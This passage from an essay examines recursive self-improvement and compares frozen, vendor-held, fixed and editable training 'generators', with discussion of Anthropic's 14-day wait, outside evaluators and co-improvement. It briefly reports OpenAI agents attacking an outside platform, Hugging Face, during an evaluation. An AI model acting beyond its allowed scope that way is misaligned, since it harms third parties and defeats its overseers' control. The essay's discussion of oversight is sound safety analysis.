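Drexler did not expect everyone to follow his advice. He thought somebody would probably build a general self-improving agent "unless actively prevented", and hoped that people would by then have powerful AI services to help contain it. His argument is therefore more useful as guidance for careful developers than as a prediction that self-changing products won't exist.

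It also deals mainly with incentives, whereas a generator can end up in a product by accident, as in Irregular's experiment. Drexler did warn that tightly connected development tools might unintentionally produce unsafe behaviour. A company that wants to keep the generator out of its product therefore has to check what its agents can access, as well as what it meant to ship.

### Laboratories that build models with models

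Keeping the generator at the laboratory may only move the problem there. Customers receive a frozen model, but the laboratory also uses that model to help build the next one. If M(n) is the nth model, then

M(n+1) = G(M(n), researchers, data)

Each model stays fixed after release but helps produce its successor. The laboratory as a whole, including its people, is therefore an editable generator.

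This is already well under way. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Tom's Hardware, citing the same document, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase, up from a few per cent before early 2025. Claude could match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but Anthropic still found large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

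The amount of code is a poor measure of research progress, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting its models as powerful. Scientific American noted that the report, which also called for a conditional pause, came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. It quoted Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, who accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train".

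According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement in a June report as AI systems designing, building and training their successors without people driving each step, and said this had not yet happened. By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more alarmed. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

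In a later post, *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Drexler argues that recursive improvement is already happening, but across many tools and people rather than inside one system that modifies itself. For example, programmers used to work out the gradients for each kind of model by hand, until software automated this and made neural networks much easier to develop. This is a good description of how laboratories work, but it is less reassuring about safety, because the process depends on people to connect its parts and AI is taking over some of that work too.

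Drexler also expected basic research to need little human intervention, because its results need not affect the outside world directly. The July 2026 incident is evidence against relying on this. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside platform for sharing models, during an evaluation, which is a normal stage of development.

Keeping the generator out of the product moves the problem to the laboratory, which is better able to handle it. The laboratory has specialist staff, good records and far fewer versions to examine than 200 separate customers would produce. But a mistake there would do more damage, because a fault that passes from one model to the next could eventually reach every customer.

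### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic announced an experiment that slows this loop. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that the delay could grow over time. The wait applies to capabilities research, which makes models more powerful, and it delays the point at which a finished artifact would become part of the generator.

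A 14-day wait before starting work on the next model has little effect now but would matter more if AI made building models much faster. If each model takes 180 days to build, the wait lengthens the cycle by about 8%. If AI cut the building time to 14 days, the same wait would double the cycle's length. Even if building took no time, the wait would limit the company to about 26 cycles a year.

In practice the delay would probably be shorter than this suggests, because researchers can presumably keep using the previous model. Two weeks is also too short to reveal faults that develop over months of use. Much depends on what tests Anthropic runs during the wait, and whether a bad result would extend it.

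Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that such evaluators assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Assessing pipelines could be more useful than the wait alone, because the evaluators would examine the generator itself. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for legislation that included embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

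Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted much more. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to make very powerful AI safe. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If Lifland is right, a 14-day wait would make almost no difference by itself.

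### Co-improvement

Another approach is to keep people involved in the research. Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, call this "co-improvement" in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want laboratories to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to designing experiments and analysing errors. Laboratories deliberately improved AI's coding, and Weston and Foerster suggest doing the same for collaboration, with new benchmarks and training data.

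They argue that this would be faster than trying to remove people from the loop, because people and AI currently have different strengths. They also think it would be safer, because people who take part at every stage have more chances to steer the research, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal.

The paper argues for a position but does not test it experimentally. Anthropic's finding that Claude was better at running experiments than at choosing goals gives some support to the claim about speed, but only while that gap lasts, and it may close. Once AI can also choose goals well, waiting for people will slow the work down, and laboratories will have to decide how much speed to give up for safety.

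Keeping people in the loop also helps only if they have time to understand what they are approving, and a researcher who faces hundreds of AI-written changes a day is unlikely to have that time. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to eventually produce a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Their proposal therefore covers how people should build an editable generator but leaves open whether anyone should ship one.

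### Four designs compared

This choice is easier for an ordinary product than for a frontier laboratory. The table compares four designs for the invoice assistant at 200 companies over 90 days. The vendor-held generator produces updates once a month, and both packaged generators run every night.

| Design | Speed of adaptation | Privacy | Testability | Rollback | Versions by day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
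| No packaged generator, with a frozen model | None | Data can stay on site | An assessor can test the only version | Not needed | 1 |
| Vendor-held generator | Monthly here, but hours are possible | Corrections normally go to the vendor | The vendor can test every version before release | The vendor can restore an earlier version for everyone | 4 |
| Fixed generator with an outside acceptance test | Overnight | Data can stay on site if the test runs there | An assessor can study the generator, but most versions get only an automatic test | Each site needs its own saved versions and records | Up to 18,001 |
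| Editable generator | Overnight, and the method itself may improve | Data can stay on site, unless the system changes what it sends | Tests of the original generator soon become weak evidence | Each site also needs earlier versions of the generator | Up to 18,001, from perhaps 200 different generators |

Keeping the generator with the vendor seems the best default for most products, because the vendor can use it to correct mistakes and can test every version before release. The main drawbacks are that customers have to share data and that one bad release can reach all of them. Releasing each update to a few customers first would reduce the second problem.

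A fixed generator makes sense where data can't leave the site, or where conditions change faster than the vendor can respond. The owner also needs enough new cases to run a meaningful, independent test. Small offices may have too few, even if they have the strongest privacy reasons for learning on site.

Vendors can also combine the designs. The vendor of the invoice assistant could retrain the weights centrally, using data from customers that agree to share it, while a fixed script at each site updates only a table of suppliers and accounts. Each company would get its own bookkeeping rules, and a clerk could read and correct the table.

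Shipping an editable generator in an ordinary product is hard to justify. Unlike a fixed generator, an editable one might discover a better way to learn, but the vendor could let it search for one in a laboratory, test the best training script it finds, and ship that script as a fixed generator.
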